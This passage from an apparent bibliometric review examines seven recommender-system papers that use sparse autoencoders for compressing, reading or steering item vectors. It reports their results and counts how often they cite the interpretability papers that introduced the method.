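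The team compared four sets of vectors on a media client's live service, with about 8.5 million users per set. The Matryoshka vectors in the table are ordinary dense vectors that still work when shortened, not Matryoshka SAEs.

| Item vectors | Storage for 100 million items | Change in click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT, an older text model | 204.8 GB | Baseline |
| Nomic, full length | 307.2 GB | +4.86% |
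| Nomic, shortened Matryoshka version | 25.6 GB | +1.89% |
| Nomic, compressed by the SAE | 25.6 GB | +3.44% |

The SAE kept most of the gain from the better text model and beat the other compressed version at the same size. This is strong evidence that compression works in practice, though it comes from one client and from a company with a commercial interest in the result. None of the steering studies above included a test on a live service.

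The design also shows a shift away from interpretability. CompresSAE keeps the 32 values furthest from zero, including negative ones, so one feature can describe two opposite kinds of item. This uses space efficiently but makes the feature harder to name. The training loss rewards getting the direction right because the search compares directions. The team did not try to find out what any feature represents.

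Vančura, Spišák and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, then got better results without an SAE by building sparsity into ELSA's own training. They started with dense item vectors and gradually removed the smallest entries. With 256 bytes per item on a set of book ratings, this method scored 0.483 for ranking accuracy, compared with 0.420 for adding an SAE after training. Full-size ELSA, which uses about 50 times as many bytes per item, scored 0.489.

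The SAE performed worse than simply training ELSA with fewer dimensions in eight of 15 comparisons. In computer vision, Sparse CLIP also replaced a separate SAE with sparse training. The SAE may prove to be a temporary solution for compression, at least when a company can retrain its recommender.

The new method restored interpretability as a by-product. Vančura and colleagues grouped books by their strongest entry, treating positive and negative values separately, and had a language model name the groups. They found recognisable groups, such as children's classics and detective fiction, but checked them only informally.

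### Venues and research groups

RecSys, the conference dedicated to recommender research, published the first PopSteer paper and the CompresSAE paper in September 2025, ten months after Wang and colleagues' preprint. The second PopSteer paper and the sparse ELSA paper appeared at the Web Conference in April 2026. The other three studies are preprints. None of the seven appeared at SIGIR, the main conference on information retrieval, but seven papers are too few to show that SIGIR has published nothing on the subject.

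Two groups wrote five of the seven papers. Martin Spišák, Vojtěch Vančura and Rodrigo Alves co-wrote all three Prague papers, which come from Recombee and two local universities. Parviz Ahmadov and Masoud Mansoury, at Delft University of Technology, wrote both PopSteer papers. No paper lists an author affiliated with an AI safety organisation.

These groups do not always cite their own earlier work. *From Knots to Knobs* does not cite *The Future is Sparse*, although they share three authors and both apply an SAE to a recommender's vectors. Its authors evidently regarded interpretation and compression as separate subjects. The second PopSteer paper does not cite the first, though both describe versions of the same method. A citation map would therefore miss both connections, but a co-authorship map would show them.

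### The recommender count

Seven papers meet the counting rule, five on reading or steering and two on compression. The paper on sparse ELSA is borderline because it uses an SAE only for comparison.

| Paper | Use | First public version | Origin works cited | Earlier recommender SAE papers | Older sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Reading | November 2024 | Cunningham, Bricken, Templeton, Gao | No | Yes |
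| Klenitskiy and colleagues | Reading and steering | 2025 | All except Templeton | Yes | Yes |
| Ahmadov and Mansoury, RecSys | Steering | August 2025 | Bricken, Gao | No | No |
| Ahmadov and Mansoury, Web Conference | Steering | January 2026 | Bricken, Gao | No | Yes |
| Spišák and colleagues | Reading and steering | January 2026 | Cunningham, Bricken, Templeton, Gao | Yes | Yes |
| Kasalický and colleagues | Compression | May 2025 | Cunningham, Bricken, Templeton, Gao | No | Yes |
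| Vančura and colleagues | Compression | 2026 | Gao | Yes | Arguably |

All five papers on reading and steering cite the origin set directly, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 57% to 100%. Both compression papers do too, but the interval for two papers is 34% to 100%. The seven papers come from four groups, and counting each group once gives an interval of 51% to 100% for the field. The entry for Wang and colleagues uses the reference list in their 2026 revision, so the original preprint may have cited fewer works.

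*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies SAEs to matrix factorization, one of the field's oldest methods. The paper is not in the count, which includes only papers whose reference lists have been completely checked.

In their compression paper, Kasalický and colleagues cite four origin works. They refer to Gao and colleagues' paper five times, mostly to explain their own design, and to each of the other three once, in a sentence on interpretability. Vančura and colleagues, who also write about compression, cite only Gao and colleagues' paper.

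Older work sometimes gets credit for SAEs. The second PopSteer paper attributes their introduction to Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes, which the first does not mention. Both versions also cite Bricken and Gao.

In Wang and colleagues' reference list, two entries about the limits of SAEs have web addresses containing a tag that names ChatGPT as the source of the link. One gives its author as "Ann.", perhaps a slip for "Anonymous". Neither entry is an origin work, so the count is unaffected. However, authors who find references through a chatbot may know little about the research behind those references.

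None of the seven papers gives AI safety as a motive, source or use in its main text. Klenitskiy and colleagues hope for more "user-aligned" recommenders, meaning ones that suit people's tastes. Wang and colleagues suggest recommending fewer crime films and thrillers to children, which would protect them from unsuitable content but is not AI safety in the origin set's sense.

### Recipe or motive

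Gao and colleagues' paper is the only origin work that all seven papers cite, and several cite it for practical help with training. In a wide SAE, some hidden units "die", or stop activating. TopK makes recovery difficult because a unit outside the top k receives no gradient from the main training loss. To revive dead units, Gao and colleagues train them to predict the error left by the active features, e = x − x̂, by adding a multiple of ‖e − ê‖² to the loss, where ê is the dead units' estimate of e.

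Wang and colleagues use a version of this remedy, as do both PopSteer papers. In the second PopSteer paper, Ahmadov and Mansoury say that a unit might count as dead after "10 million tokens" without activity. Their recommender handles films, beers and restaurants, so they evidently took the example, like the method, from work on language models. Kasalický and colleagues use another of Gao's techniques, training the SAE to rebuild each vector with k features and again with 4k. Vančura and colleagues use neither technique and cite Gao only for observing that units can die.

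There is a good case for counting such citations as acknowledgement of safety research. The borrowed technique affects whether the SAE trains properly, so these citations usually reflect more reliance on earlier work than background mentions do. If a recommender company uses a tool that safety researchers developed, a measure that ignored the citation would understate the researchers' influence.

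On the other hand, the citation doesn't show why anyone developed the tool. Kasalický and colleagues also cite the paper that introduced Adam, a standard training algorithm, and nobody would take that as a view on why Adam was developed. Vančura and colleagues could have cited any paper that described dead units. Someone who read only their paper would not learn that SAEs are connected with interpreting language models, let alone with safety.

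The second argument is more convincing if the question is whether recommender researchers recognise SAEs as a product of safety research, and the first if the question is whether they credit the people whose work they use. Direct citation measures only that credit, so a recipe citation still counts as a "yes" for direct citation, while the separate entry for naming safety remains a "no".

Six of the seven papers cite an origin work for something other than engineering, usually the finding that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons. The exception is the paper by Vančura and colleagues. The six papers credit interpretability research, but their authors wanted to use it for better recommendations or smaller vectors.
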